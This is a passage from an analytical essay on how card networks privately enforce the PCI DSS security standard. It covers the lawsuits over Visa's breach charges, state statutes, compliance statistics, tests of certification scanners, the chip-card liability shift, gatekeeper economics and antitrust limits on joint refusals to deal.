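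Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that Visa had no factual basis for the charges and had broken its own rules by imposing them. Trustwave, the forensic investigator, had found that Genesco failed three of the twelve main PCI DSS requirements and that each failure contributed to the theft. A Visa employee who reviewed the report agreed about two of the failures, on remote access and on monitoring critical files, but disagreed about the firewall. Visa approved the charge in November 2011, relying only on summaries by its staff.

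The banks could have appealed to Visa, but they and Genesco decided not to because Visa had refused to provide some of the information they wanted and they expected the process to favour Visa. That information concerned whether the charge was justified, so Genesco's complaint was partly about having to argue its case without seeing the evidence.

In July 2013 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee refused to dismiss Genesco's claims for unjust enrichment, restitution and violations of California's unfair competition law. It found the claims plausible enough for the case to continue. In March 2014 the court was still considering how much of Genesco's computer network and its lawyers' investigation Visa could examine. The two companies later settled. The case showed that a merchant could get a serious hearing against Visa, but it did not establish that the charges were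 unlawful.

Sally Beauty got closer to such a ruling. An investigator found that the company's violations of PCI DSS had enabled its second breach, in 2015. Visa charged Fifth Third $14.29 million, which Sally Beauty paid. A Texas trial court then held that the charge was an unenforceable penalty and ordered Visa to repay about $14.3 million.

The Texas Second Court of Appeals (2021) reversed that decision on 9 December 2021. Sudderth rejected all three of Sally Beauty's arguments.

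Sally Beauty mainly argued that the charge compensated Visa for fraud losses that the issuers had suffered, not Visa. Sudderth replied that a party can recover what it owes to others because of a breach, as long as the other side could foresee this. She compared the card network to a large building project, in which a contractor may have to pay the owner for a delay and then recover the money from the subcontractor who caused it. Visa had told Fifth Third in its rules exactly who would be paid and how. The building comparison is a little generous to Visa, because Visa owes the issuers only what it collects, but the court held that a conditional debt was enough.

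Sally Beauty also objected that the charge didn't settle everything, because Visa could still impose fines and issuers might still sue. The court answered that fines and loss recovery compensate for different things, and that nobody had charged Fifth Third twice. Sally Beauty's last objection was that the formula couldn't be a reasonable estimate because Visa could rewrite it at any time. The court saw no reason why an unused power to change the formula would make the existing one disproportionate.

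Sally Beauty did not argue that $14.29 million was too much compared with the losses issuers could expect, although this is the usual way to show that a charge is a penalty. The decision therefore supports the structure of Visa's programme more than its amounts. Another merchant could still argue that the allowance of up to $7.00 per account is too high, particularly if issuers replaced few of the cards.

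The court also revived a counterclaim by Visa, without deciding whether its allegations were true. Visa alleged that Sally Beauty had signed a fraudulent statement of PCI DSS compliance in October 2014, between its two breaches. Merchants sign these statements every year, and the ruling gives them a reason to read each one carefully.

The court sent the case back for further proceedings, and Sally Beauty appealed to the Texas Supreme Court, which appears to have declined to hear the appeal. The Retail Industry Leaders Association's page *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc* describes the briefs that the association's litigation arm filed in support of Sally Beauty.

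Banks and retailers disagreed about whether the programme is fair. The American Bankers Association, which supported Visa, called the charge a fixed and capped way to settle losses that would otherwise be hard to measure. It warned that if merchants could escape the charge, banks and their customers would pay for thefts they couldn't prevent. It also said that merchants had more than six times as many card data breaches as financial institutions, but this is weak evidence of carelessness, since there are far more merchants than banks. The retailers argue in RILA's *Visa Double Dipping in Fraud Cases, Shifting Costs to Retail* that the programme pays issuers twice, a complaint that involves interchange, the fee issuers keep from each purchase.

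The retailers have a point, to the extent that issuers set interchange income aside for fraud. But careful merchants pay interchange too. If issuers had to cover every theft from these fees, careful merchants would help pay for their careless competitors' breaches, and all merchants would have much less financial reason to comply with PCI DSS.

### Spec's and Landry's against their banks

A merchant can also argue that its contract with the acquirer doesn't require it to pay, without challenging the card brand. Spec's did this successfully after malware compromised its payment system in 2012 and 2013. Visa and Mastercard charged Spec's processor, First Data, which then withheld $6.2 million of Spec's card revenue.

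The merchant agreement contained a broad indemnity in which Spec's promised to protect First Data, Visa and Mastercard against "any and all claims", according to the law firm Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor*. But the agreement also excluded liability for consequential damages, which are losses that result only indirectly from a breach. The parties disputed whether the card brands' charges were consequential damages.

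In *Spec's Family Partners v. First Data Merchant Servs* (Cook, 2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the card networks' charges were consequential damages, which the contract excluded. According to the law firm Orrick (2019), the court accepted that thefts and charges were natural results of breaking PCI DSS, but found that they did not necessarily follow, since a merchant can violate the standard for years without a theft. First Data also relied on a clause that made Spec's responsible for "third-party fees", but the court read this as covering only routine processing charges. First Data had therefore broken the contract by keeping Spec's money.

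The decision surprised acquirers and retailers, who had commonly assumed that merchants always end up paying, according to Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication. The opinion has limited value as a precedent because the court did not recommend it for full publication. Acquirers can also protect themselves by naming the brands' charges in new contracts. Still, the case shows a weakness in pass-through clauses. First Data had to pay Visa and Mastercard regardless, but it could recover the money from Spec's only if their contract clearly covered the charges.

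Landry's, which runs restaurants, hotels and casinos across the United States, lost a similar dispute. Judge Duncan (2023) writes in *Paymentech, L.L.C. v. Landry's Incorporated* that hackers began compromising card data at several of its businesses in 2014. Visa and Mastercard charged Landry's acquirer, JPMorgan Chase and its subsidiary Paymentech, over the breach, and Chase sued Landry's for the money. Landry's argued that it didn't have to cover the charges because they were penalties.

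The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Chase. According to Justia's *Paymentech v. Landry's* (2023), the court reasoned that the debt was Landry's own because it arose from Landry's conduct under the merchant agreement. The agreement required Landry's to follow the card brands' rules and security standards. The lower court had dismissed the claims Landry's brought against Visa and Mastercard.

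The Fifth Circuit described each brand as "an arbiter of sorts" that balances the interests of acquirers and issuers after a theft. The description is useful but generous, because unlike an ordinary arbiter, the brand also wrote the rules, decides whether to pursue a charge, and needs both groups of banks as customers. That need probably restrains the brand, since acquirers would resist excessive bills and issuers would resent a brand that never collected.

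Spec's and Landry's got different results largely because their contracts and arguments differed. Both cases leave the card brands in a strong position, because the parties disputed only whether the acquirer or the merchant would bear the cost.

### The states that put PCI DSS into law

Three American states, Nevada, Minnesota and Washington, have given PCI DSS some support in statute.

Nevada went furthest, with a law that took effect in 2010 and requires businesses in the state that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. The duty applies regardless of the merchant agreement's terms. A business that complies is also protected from liability for damages after a breach, unless it was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. Because the law refers to the current version, merchants' legal duties change whenever the council, which five card companies founded, publishes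 a new one.

Minnesota's Plastic Card Security Act of 2007 turns one of PCI DSS's central rules into law, though it doesn't mention the standard. Businesses may not keep a card's security code, PIN data or full magnetic stripe data after the issuer has approved the payment, except for debit payments with a PIN, where they may keep it for 48 hours. A business that breaks this rule and then suffers a breach must reimburse issuers for reasonable costs such as replacing cards and refunding customers.

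Washington's 2010 law also lets issuers recover the cost of replacing cards. Businesses with more than 6 million card payments a year, as well as processors and vendors, are liable if their failure to take reasonable care caused the breach. A business is not liable if it had encrypted the data, or if an assessment within the previous year had certified that it complied with PCI DSS.

The Minnesota and Washington laws let issuers sue the merchant directly, which the brands' contracts do not. An issuer doesn't have to wait for Visa to decide that a theft qualifies for GCAR, and it can claim its actual costs instead of a share of whatever Visa collects. In December 2014, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed issuers to pursue a claim against the retailer Target under the state's law.

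The Nevada and Washington laws also reward compliance by protecting merchants that can prove it. The card brands can't offer this protection, because a contract between Visa and a bank can't stop a customer or another company from suing the merchant. But the contracts bound merchants in all three states to PCI DSS before these laws existed.

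## What PCI DSS has achieved

Card contracts bind merchants to PCI DSS almost everywhere, but many organisations don't fully comply. The best-known figures show full compliance falling from 43.4% in 2020 to 14.3% in 2023. These figures probably understate the standard's effectiveness, because an organisation that misses a single control counts as non-compliant. There is little evidence on whether PCI DSS prevents thefts. The clearest success in American card security came from a different rule, which made whichever party lacked chip technology pay for counterfeit fraud.

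### How many organisations comply

The compliance figures come from Verizon, the American telecoms company, whose consultants also carry out PCI DSS assessments. The *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) counts an organisation as fully compliant if an assessor finds every applicable control in place at an interim check, several months before the final yearly assessment. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment. The figures therefore measure how many keep their controls in place between yearly assessments, and many of those that fail the interim check will fix the problems in time to pass the final one.

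Verizon also reports the control gap, which is the average share of required controls that assessors found missing.

| Year | Full compliance | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Only half as many organisations were fully compliant in 2023 as in 2019, yet the average organisation was missing fewer controls. The version of PCI DSS in force in 2023 had 252 detailed requirements, so missing 4.5% of them means failing about 11. Full compliance is hard with so many requirements. A business with an independent 99% chance of meeting each one would meet all 252 only 8% of the time.

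Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop in compliance to preparing for version 4.0. The 14.3% figure seems to be the latest, since Verizon's *PCI DSS requirements for banks*, written after the move to version 4.0.1, still cites it, so it is too early to tell whether compliance recovered after the transition.

Companies also did poorly at interim checks in earlier years. Verizon's 2015 report put the failure rate at 80%, down from 88.9% a year earlier and 92.5% the year before that, according to Digital Transactions. Security Magazine (2015) reported that most companies tended to upgrade their security only as a yearly check approached.

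The sample is also narrow. Six assessment firms, including Verizon, supplied the reports, and Verizon does not claim that they represent all PCI DSS assessments. The sample excludes most merchants, because a merchant that only fills in a questionnaire does not produce this kind of report.

The number of organisations also seems small. The 2023 percentages for the standard's twelve main requirements all correspond to whole numbers out of 63, which suggests a sample of 63, and 14.3% is 9 out of 63. By the same reasoning, the 32.4% in 2022 is 11 out of 34. Even if those 34 were a random sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 19% to 49%. Verizon considers its 2021 results unreliable because the pandemic reduced the number of assessments.

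In 2023, organisations did worst on the requirement to test their security regularly, which fewer than half met in full. A fifth couldn't show that they had run all four quarterly external scans in the past year, and about a quarter had not installed all the necessary security patches on time. These are basic, recurring tasks that a business can easily neglect between assessments.

Compliance also varied widely by region. *Ignoring the PCI Data Security Standard Could Cost You!* (Tibbetts, 2020) cites rates from Verizon's 2019 report of 69.6% in Asia-Pacific, 48% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 20.4% in the Americas. The standard is the same everywhere, so the differences must have another cause, such as how strictly local acquirers enforce it or which companies hire these assessors.

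### A comparison with public regulation

Soonwon Park and John Hastings of Dakota State University blame weak enforcement for the low compliance rate. In *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, they compare the standard with HIPAA, the GDPR and NIS2, and find that it has the lowest "success rate" and the smallest penalties. They calculate the largest possible penalty for a company with Meta's 2023 revenue of $134.9 billion.

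| Rules | Success rate | Basis for the rate | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 32% | Verizon's figure for 2022 | $1.2 million a year |
| HIPAA | 92% | 22 penalties in 2022 | $8.4 million |
| GDPR | 87% | 493 penalties in 2022 | $5.4 billion |
| NIS2 | 70% | 19 of 27 countries expected to adopt it by the end of 2025 | $2.7 billion |

The comparison doesn't work, because the four rates measure different things. Only the PCI DSS figure comes from assessors who inspected organisations. For HIPAA and the GDPR, Park and Hastings infer compliance from how rarely regulators punished anyone:

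success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties ÷ organisations)

HIPAA covers an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, so 22 penalties give a rate of 91% to 93%. But the multiplier of 10,000 is arbitrary. If it were 1,000, HIPAA's rate would be about 99%. If it were 100,000, HIPAA's rate would be between 12% and 27%, and the GDPR's would be below zero.

The formula also gives a perfect score to a regulator that never penalises anyone. HIPAA's rate rose to about 95% in 2023 only because the number of penalties fell from 22 to 13. The formula is therefore unsuitable for testing whether strong enforcement improves compliance.

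Park and Hastings cite some direct evidence on GDPR compliance from the software company Talend, which found that only 30% of organisations in 2018, and 42% in 2019, could answer people's requests for their own data within the legal time limit. These rates are close to those Verizon reported for PCI DSS, but Talend tested only one GDPR duty, soon after the law took effect.

The NIS2 figure is a forecast of how many EU countries would write NIS2 into national law. It does not measure how many hospitals or power companies follow the directive. Only 8 of the 27 countries had written it into law by May 2025.

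Park and Hastings also underestimate the penalty for violating PCI DSS. They take a fine of up to $100,000 a month from industry sources and multiply it by twelve, for a maximum of $1.2 million a year. This leaves out the threat of losing the ability to accept cards, as well as loss recovery, which cost Sally Beauty $14.29 million for one breach, almost 12 times that maximum. Comparing a flat fine with Meta's revenue also makes it look trivial, but $1.2 million would bankrupt most cafés.

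PCI DSS and public data protection regulation also overlap. Tibbetts notes that after a theft of card data, the British data protection regulator considers whether the company had the measures that PCI DSS requires. A British merchant that neglects the standard therefore risks a fine from the regulator as well as the card brands' charges.

Their criticism that acquirers have to discipline merchants they want to keep as customers doesn't depend on the rates, so these problems don't weaken it. Some older evidence suggests that this conflict of interest affects what acquirers tell the card brands. Around 2014, the Merchant Acquirers' Committee, a trade group, surveyed 25 acquirers that together served 1.14 million merchants. Digital Transactions reported that the survey found 69% compliance among Level 2 merchants, while Visa's figure was 88%. Branden Williams, the consultant who oversaw the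 survey, said much of the gap could come from acquirers over-reporting compliance to Visa. The survey covered only about 15% of American merchants, so differences in the sample could also explain part of the gap.

Park and Hastings recommend an independent monitor and public disclosure of which merchants comply. They prefer these measures to higher fines, which might lead merchants to stop accepting cards. An independent monitor would address the conflict of interest directly. Disclosure would probably have less effect, at least on shoppers, because they rarely pay for card fraud and so have little reason to avoid a careless merchant.

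### Tests of the inspectors

A merchant can pass its checks and still be insecure if the checks are poor. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested this in 2019 by building an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the rules required merchants to fix 26 of those before passing.

The researchers then ordered scans from six companies, four of which the PCI Security Standards Council had approved. Their list prices ranged from about $240 to $2,995 a year. Each company first scanned the shop with all its flaws. The researchers then fixed only what the company required and ordered another scan, to find the least a merchant could do and still pass.

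All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best approved scanner left 7 of the 29 detectable flaws in place, and the other approved ones left 15 to 18. The two unapproved scanners left 20 and 25. None of the six noticed that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection.

Five of the six scanners also broke the council's scanning guidelines by passing flaws they had found. All six found that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required a fix. Better detection technology wouldn't solve this problem, since scanning companies, like assessors, depend on the merchants they check.

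Rahaman and colleagues also ran a simpler scanner on 1,203 real online shops. It found that 1,031 of them (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more. The researchers didn't know which shops had passed an official scan, but assumed that most had, because acquirers require it.

The 86% depends heavily on one common flaw. In 760 cases, the site loaded code from another company without checking whether anyone had altered it. Thieves can exploit this to copy card details as customers type them, much as they did at the coat shop. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS added requirements for merchants to list, authorise and monitor the code on their payment pages. The scanners may also have improved since 2019, so these results are better evidence of how certification can fail than of how often it fails now.

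Even accurate inspections of individual companies can miss weaknesses in how their systems work together. *The 3DS Oracle* (2026) describes one such weakness in an identity check for online card payments. The merchant, payment gateway, card network and issuer all held valid compliance certificates, but no single audit covered the interaction between their systems.

### Whether compliance prevents breaches

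The most direct evidence that PCI DSS prevents thefts is a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. According to Dark Reading, 64% of compliant organisations reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38% of non-compliant ones. However, the security company Imperva sponsored the survey, and organisations reported their own breaches. Companies with large security budgets are more likely both to comply and to avoid breaches, so the standard may not have caused the difference.

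eWeek's *PCI DSS-Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* reports that 88% of the survey's respondents did not agree that compliance reduced the number of breaches. They may have underestimated the standard's effect, but they were in a good position to see how much of the compliance work was paperwork.

Better evidence is hard to get, partly because investigators often judge compliance after the theft. Thieves stole 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, although assessors had marked it as compliant. According to Vijayan (2015), the council holds that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so any breached company must have been non-compliant. On that definition, no breach could count as evidence against PCI DSS.

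Vijayan adds that the argument had some empirical support, because Verizon found that none of the breached companies it studied had been fully compliant at the time. But very few companies in general were fully compliant in those years. If one company in five complied on a given day and compliance had no effect on the risk of a breach, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that ten breached companies were all non-compliant. Forensic investigators also search harder for violations than routine assessors do, and they already know that something went wrong.

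A fairer test would compare similar businesses before and after only some of them came under the standard. Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, used this kind of design for the GDPR and estimated that the law reduced the supply of stolen data, by 60% on one measure. That estimate is better evidence for public regulation than Park and Hastings's success rates. PCI DSS is harder to study this way because the card brands imposed it worldwide, leaving few comparable merchants outside it.

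Comparing merchants on either side of the Level 1 threshold of 6 million payments a year might show whether full assessments prevent thefts. If they do, breaches should be less common just above the threshold than just below it. The card brands and acquirers hold most of the data for such a study, but nobody has done it. PCI DSS probably prevents some thefts, because measures such as patching and encryption are useful, but nobody knows how many.

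### The chip-card liability shift

The card brands took a simpler approach to counterfeit cards. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so copied data is much less useful. Counterfeiting was the main type of American card fraud in 2015, according to Visa's *Card-present counterfeit fraud down by 82% thanks to chip* (2018), but few shops could read chips.

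On 1 October 2015, the brands changed who paid for this fraud in the United States, without requiring merchants to buy new terminals. If a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a till that couldn't read chips, the loss now fell on the merchant, as PYMNTS explains. The issuer generally still paid if it had not put a chip in the card.

Visa's updates from 2017, 2018 and 2019 show how quickly merchants responded. The first two storefront shares below are estimates based on the later ones.

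| Date | US locations that took chip cards | Share of storefronts | Fall in counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | Under 10% | |
| March 2017 | 2.3 million | About 50% | 58% in a year |
| March 2018 | 2.9 million | 63% | 76% from December 2015 to December 2017 |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% | 87% from September 2015 to March 2019 |

Issuers also adopted chip cards, increasing the number of Visa chip cards in the United States from 159 million in September 2015 to 521 million in June 2019.

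The national effect was smaller than 87%, because that figure covers only merchants that had upgraded, and some counterfeiters probably moved to shops that still relied on the stripe. Counterfeit fraud across all American merchants still fell by 62%, and the overall rate of fraud in face-to-face payments fell by 40%. These figures come from Visa, which had promoted the change but was also well placed to measure fraud on its network. Some merchants would presumably have upgraded anyway, so the liability shift probably explains only part of the decline. The brands also reduced charges after data thefts for merchants with enough chip terminals, which gave large retailers another reason to buy them.

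The figures also leave out online fraud. A chip doesn't protect a card number that a customer types into a website, and online theft remained common. Verizon cites a security firm's count of 9,290 online shops infected with card-stealing code at some point in 2022.

The liability shift worked with very little inspection. For each disputed payment, the bank and the network could check whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal had read it. They didn't need a questionnaire or an assessor's opinion, so merchants couldn't get around the rule by buying a certificate from a lenient inspector. Each merchant could also compare the cost of a terminal with its own losses. Spending $1,000 on new terminals made sense for a jeweller that lost $5,000 a year to counterfeit cards, but not for a café that lost $50.

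Charging merchants for losses after data thefts gives them a weaker incentive, because most will never have to pay. Protecting card data also takes hundreds of measures, many of which the card brand can't observe from a payment. Inspection is therefore hard to avoid, even though it is often poor.

Shifting losses works best when one visible measure prevents most of the harm and each loss can be traced to whoever failed to adopt it. It also lets the company that bears the loss decide whether to adopt the measure. Nearly four years after the liability shift, a fifth of American storefronts still didn't take chip cards. That was tolerable for counterfeit fraud, because merchants that took the risk could usually afford the losses. Shifting losses would be a poor way to prevent harm too large for the responsible company to repay.

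## The conditions under which private enforcement holds

A gatekeeper is a firm that can prevent someone else's misconduct by withholding a service. An acquirer that can stop a careless merchant from taking cards is a gatekeeper, and so is the card brand above it. This power works only if the threat is large enough to change the merchant's behaviour and the gatekeeper has a reason to carry it out. Each requirement depends on a comparison of costs, and the two comparisons give seven conditions that apply to any supplier.

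### Theories of gatekeeping

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should punish people who neither commit a wrong nor gain most from it but might have prevented it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman calls this "gatekeeper liability" when it applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. For example, an accountant who won't sign false accounts may keep a company from selling shares. Kraakman's gatekeepers act because they face legal penalties, and an acquirer polices merchants under a similar threat, since its contract with Visa or Mastercard makes it pay for their breaches.

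Some gatekeepers are much stronger than others. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes an outside auditor that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire in 2012. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to approve Facebook's reports, and Facebook could respond by hiring someone else. Van Loo argues that a large company has more power when it polices its own suppliers and business partners, because losing its business can ruin them.

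Card payments have both weak and strong gatekeepers. A PCI DSS assessor is weak, in much the same position as Facebook's auditor. An acquirer is also weak, though to a lesser extent, because a merchant can move to another bank. The card brand is much harder to leave, since a merchant that changes banks still has to deal with the same brand. Van Loo's strong gatekeepers are mostly customers of the firms they police, but the brand is strong even though it sells a service, because a gatekeeper's strength depends mainly on which side can more easily do without the other.

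Governments often back private enforcement. The companies Van Loo describes police others because public agencies require it. Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016) describes a less formal arrangement. After millions of people protested against the Stop Online Piracy Act in January 2012 and the American bill was defeated, large internet firms carried out much of it anyway through secret handshake agreements, with tacit support from the United States and other governments. Payment companies may have needed this encouragement because they lose little when a website sells a fake handbag. The card brands needed less encouragement to protect card data, because the issuers that paid for the fraud were their own customers.

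### When a firm complies

A firm that cares only about money will follow a standard if:

C < p × (F + L) + q × V

- C is the yearly cost of compliance, beyond what the firm would spend on security anyway.
- p is the yearly chance that a non-compliant firm has a breach and must pay for it.
- F is the fines that follow such a breach.
- L is the charge for other parties' losses, which the card brands call loss recovery.
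- q is the yearly chance that a non-compliant firm loses access to the service.
- V is the value of that access, meaning the profit the firm would lose before it found a replacement.

Suppose compliance would cost a national retailer $500,000 a year. If the retailer doesn't comply, it has a 2% chance each year of a breach that leads to $13.4 million in charges, roughly what Visa charged Genesco's banks plus one maximum fine. It also has a 1% chance each year of losing card payments worth $50 million. The compliance cost, the percentages and the $50 million are invented.

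| Threat | Calculation | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and loss recovery | 2% × $13.4 million | $268,000 |
| Lost access | 1% × $50 million | $500,000 |
| Both | | $768,000 |

The charges alone amount to just over half the cost of compliance. The expected loss from losing access equals that cost, so on its own it would leave the retailer indifferent. Together, they make complying $268,000 a year cheaper than not complying.

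This result depends heavily on q. If the retailer thinks its chance of losing access is below about 0.46% a year, it saves money by ignoring the standard. A large chain may well believe that its bank would never drop it.

The example also assumes that compliance removes both risks. But investigators usually find some violation after a theft, so even a merchant that tried hard to comply may have to pay. If compliance only halves the 2% risk, it saves an expected $134,000 a year in charges instead of $268,000. The retailer would still comply, but would gain less by doing so.

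Bankruptcy limits how much a larger penalty can deter. A company that could pay at most $5 million has no financial reason to fear a $13.4 million bill more than a $5 million one. Its expected cost from the charges therefore stays at $100,000 a year even if the brand raises them further.

### When a gatekeeper enforces

The retailer's estimate of q depends on what its gatekeeper is likely to do. A gatekeeper has a financial reason to act if:

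H > P + R

- H is the expected yearly harm that the gatekeeper avoids by acting, counting only harm that it would bear itself.
- P is the yearly profit that it expects to lose by acting.
- R is the expected yearly legal cost of acting, for example if the customer sues.

Suppose the acquirer is deciding whether to drop the retailer. The acquirer earns $150,000 a year from the account and sees a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $1 million, so P + R is $160,000. A breach would cost $13.4 million, but the merchant agreement lets the acquirer recover the charges from the retailer. The acquirer expects to pay 10% of the bill itself, perhaps because the retailer might go bankrupt. H is 2% × 10% × $13.4 million, or $26,800. This is less than P + R, so the acquirer keeps the account.

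If the merchant agreement didn't cover the charges, as First Data's agreement with Spec's did not, H would be $268,000 and the acquirer would drop the retailer. The acquirer breaks even when it expects to be left with about 60% of the bill.

Indemnities therefore make the retailer more careful, because it pays for its own breaches, but they give the acquirer less reason to supervise it. Cannon and McCormack argue in *The Currency of Progress?* that acquirers also have little incentive to resist higher fines, because they can deduct the money from the merchant's card revenue. A brand that wanted stricter acquirers could forbid them to pass on some of the fines. In this example, dropping the retailer would cost the acquirer less than keeping it if the brand fined the acquirer $200,000 for every year that the retailer stayed non-compliant and the acquirer couldn't pass the fine on.

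Milder measures are easier to justify. Suppose the acquirer demands a new assessment, which halves the risk of a breach but carries a 5% chance that the retailer leaves for another bank. The acquirer avoids $13,400 in expected harm and gives up $7,500 in expected profit. Demanding the assessment is worthwhile even with $1,000 of legal risk.

Gatekeepers can also enforce too much. A bank that earns $200 a year from a café and expects $300 in losses it can't recover will drop the café, even if card payments bring the café $20,000 a year in profit. The Laboratorium (2023), a blog, describes an economic model of a similar problem, in which online platforms may remove too much or too little user content depending on their liability. Making a gatekeeper liable for more harm can therefore lead it to drop legitimate customers as well as careless ones.

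### Seven conditions

Private enforcement is likely to work if seven conditions hold. If one fails, it weakens one or both of the inequalities.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The service has few substitutes | V is small |
| The gatekeeper bears the harm | H is small |
| Someone can see breaches and trace them to a firm | p and H are small |
| Someone can check compliance with the standard | q is about the same for compliant and non-compliant firms |
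| Sanctions are graduated | P and R are high for every available sanction |
| No single customer is too large to lose | P is very high for the largest customers |
| Rival gatekeepers apply the same rule | V is small and P is high |

The value of access depends on how easily the firm can replace the service. Tusikov's chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* describes payment providers as especially powerful regulators because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have such large market shares that a website may struggle to replace them. If the retailer could find another way to take payments within a month, at a total cost of $2 million, V would fall from $50 million to $2 million. The two threats together would then be worth only $288,000, and the retailer would not comply.

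Scholars disagree about how often gatekeepers will bear enough of the harm unless a law makes them. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* argues that in many situations contracts alone should give certifiers enough reason to screen products accurately, though it accepts that markets may fail. By contrast, *Compliance Gatekeepers* finds that the outside advisers who design and review companies' compliance systems rarely face lawsuits, even after huge failures, and that private arrangements don't make up for this. PCI DSS assessors seem closer to these advisers, since the card brands don't bill them for breaches.

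A system can be good at detecting breaches but bad at checking compliance. Issuers can often use fraud patterns to trace stolen card data to the retailer that lost it, but yearly assessments are much less reliable. Unreliable assessments weaken the threat of exclusion because compliant firms can be excluded too. Suppose a gatekeeper excludes 1% of non-compliant retailers each year but mistakenly excludes 0.6% of compliant ones. Compliance then reduces the risk of exclusion by only 0.4 percentage points, which is worth $200,000 a year to the retailer. Adding the $268,000 in avoided charges brings the total to $468,000, which is less than the cost of compliance.

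If nobody can detect a breach, the gatekeeper has to rely on good checks. This matters most for standards meant to prevent rare disasters, because there may be no breach to detect until it is too late.

Graduated sanctions give a gatekeeper penalties it is willing to use. Mastercard's fines rise with each violation in a year, and an acquirer can demand a new assessment long before it considers ending the merchant agreement. A gatekeeper that can only cut off service will ignore most violations, and its customers will probably notice.

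The size of the customer matters for the same reason. Suppose an acquirer earns $3 million a year from an airline with the same 2% risk of a breach, and expects to pay 10% of any bill itself. Even without legal costs, the bill would have to exceed $1.5 billion before dropping the airline made financial sense. A card brand is in a better position to enforce its rules because it serves so many merchants that few of them could seriously hurt it by leaving.

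A gatekeeper's ability to enforce a rule also depends on whether its rivals enforce it. If they waive the rule, a customer cut off by one supplier can go to another, and the strict supplier loses revenue without making anyone safer. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, which studies the professionals involved in business transactions, argues that one gatekeeper's ability to deter fraud may depend on the others. A common standard helps by letting each supplier ask for the same thing. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), observe that global private regulation often has no competing rule-makers. For example, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission account for 85% of international standards for the design or performance of manufactured goods. The PCI Security Standards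 Council has a similar position in card security.

Strength in one condition can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If a service is very valuable, even a small risk of exclusion can deter breaches. But the inequalities multiply probabilities by amounts, so enforcement can fail if one condition is entirely unmet. If nobody can detect breaches or check compliance, even a billion-dollar fine has no effect.

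### Shared rules and the law on boycotts

Suppliers that want to apply the same rule face a legal problem, because a joint refusal by competitors to serve someone may be an illegal boycott. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company injured by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including some boycotts, as illegal *per se*, meaning they don't consider justifications.

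The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) concerned a private enforcement system that closely resembled the card brands'. To stop other companies from copying their designs, the Guild's 176 dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because of threats. The Guild sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its own members, and fined one of them $1,500. It also sent manufacturers red cards naming uncooperative retailers, much as Mastercard's MATCH database now shows acquirers which merchants have been excluded.

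The court upheld an order to stop the boycott. It called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made its own rules and punished violations in its own tribunals. The Guild wanted to prove that its methods were reasonable and had benefited manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers, but the court held that this evidence didn't matter. It also held that the boycott would not have been justified even if copying dresses had been unlawful in every state.

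This suggests that a good purpose may not protect a joint refusal. But the Guild was trying to destroy a competing kind of business. Companies that enforce a safety standard could more plausibly deny having that aim, especially if they don't compete with the firms they exclude.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1961, involved something closer to a safety standard. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, a manufacturer, alleged that competitors influenced the tests and that gas companies refused to supply gas for its unapproved burner, which it said was safer and more efficient than approved ones. Without a gas supply, the burner couldn't be sold. The lower courts had dismissed the case because they saw no harm to the public, but the Supreme Court let it continue, without deciding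 whether the allegations were true.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when a joint refusal to deal is illegal *per se*. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled one member, Pacific, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices but lost its yearly rebate, which had been worth about $10,000. The court declined to condemn the expulsion automatically. It said the boycotts it had condemned this way generally aimed to disadvantage competitors and had no plausible benefit for efficiency. They often cut off something a competitor needed, and the companies behind them frequently dominated the market. A boycott can be illegal *per se* without having all of these features, but for a cooperative like this one, the court required evidence of market power or exclusive control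 of something essential to competition.

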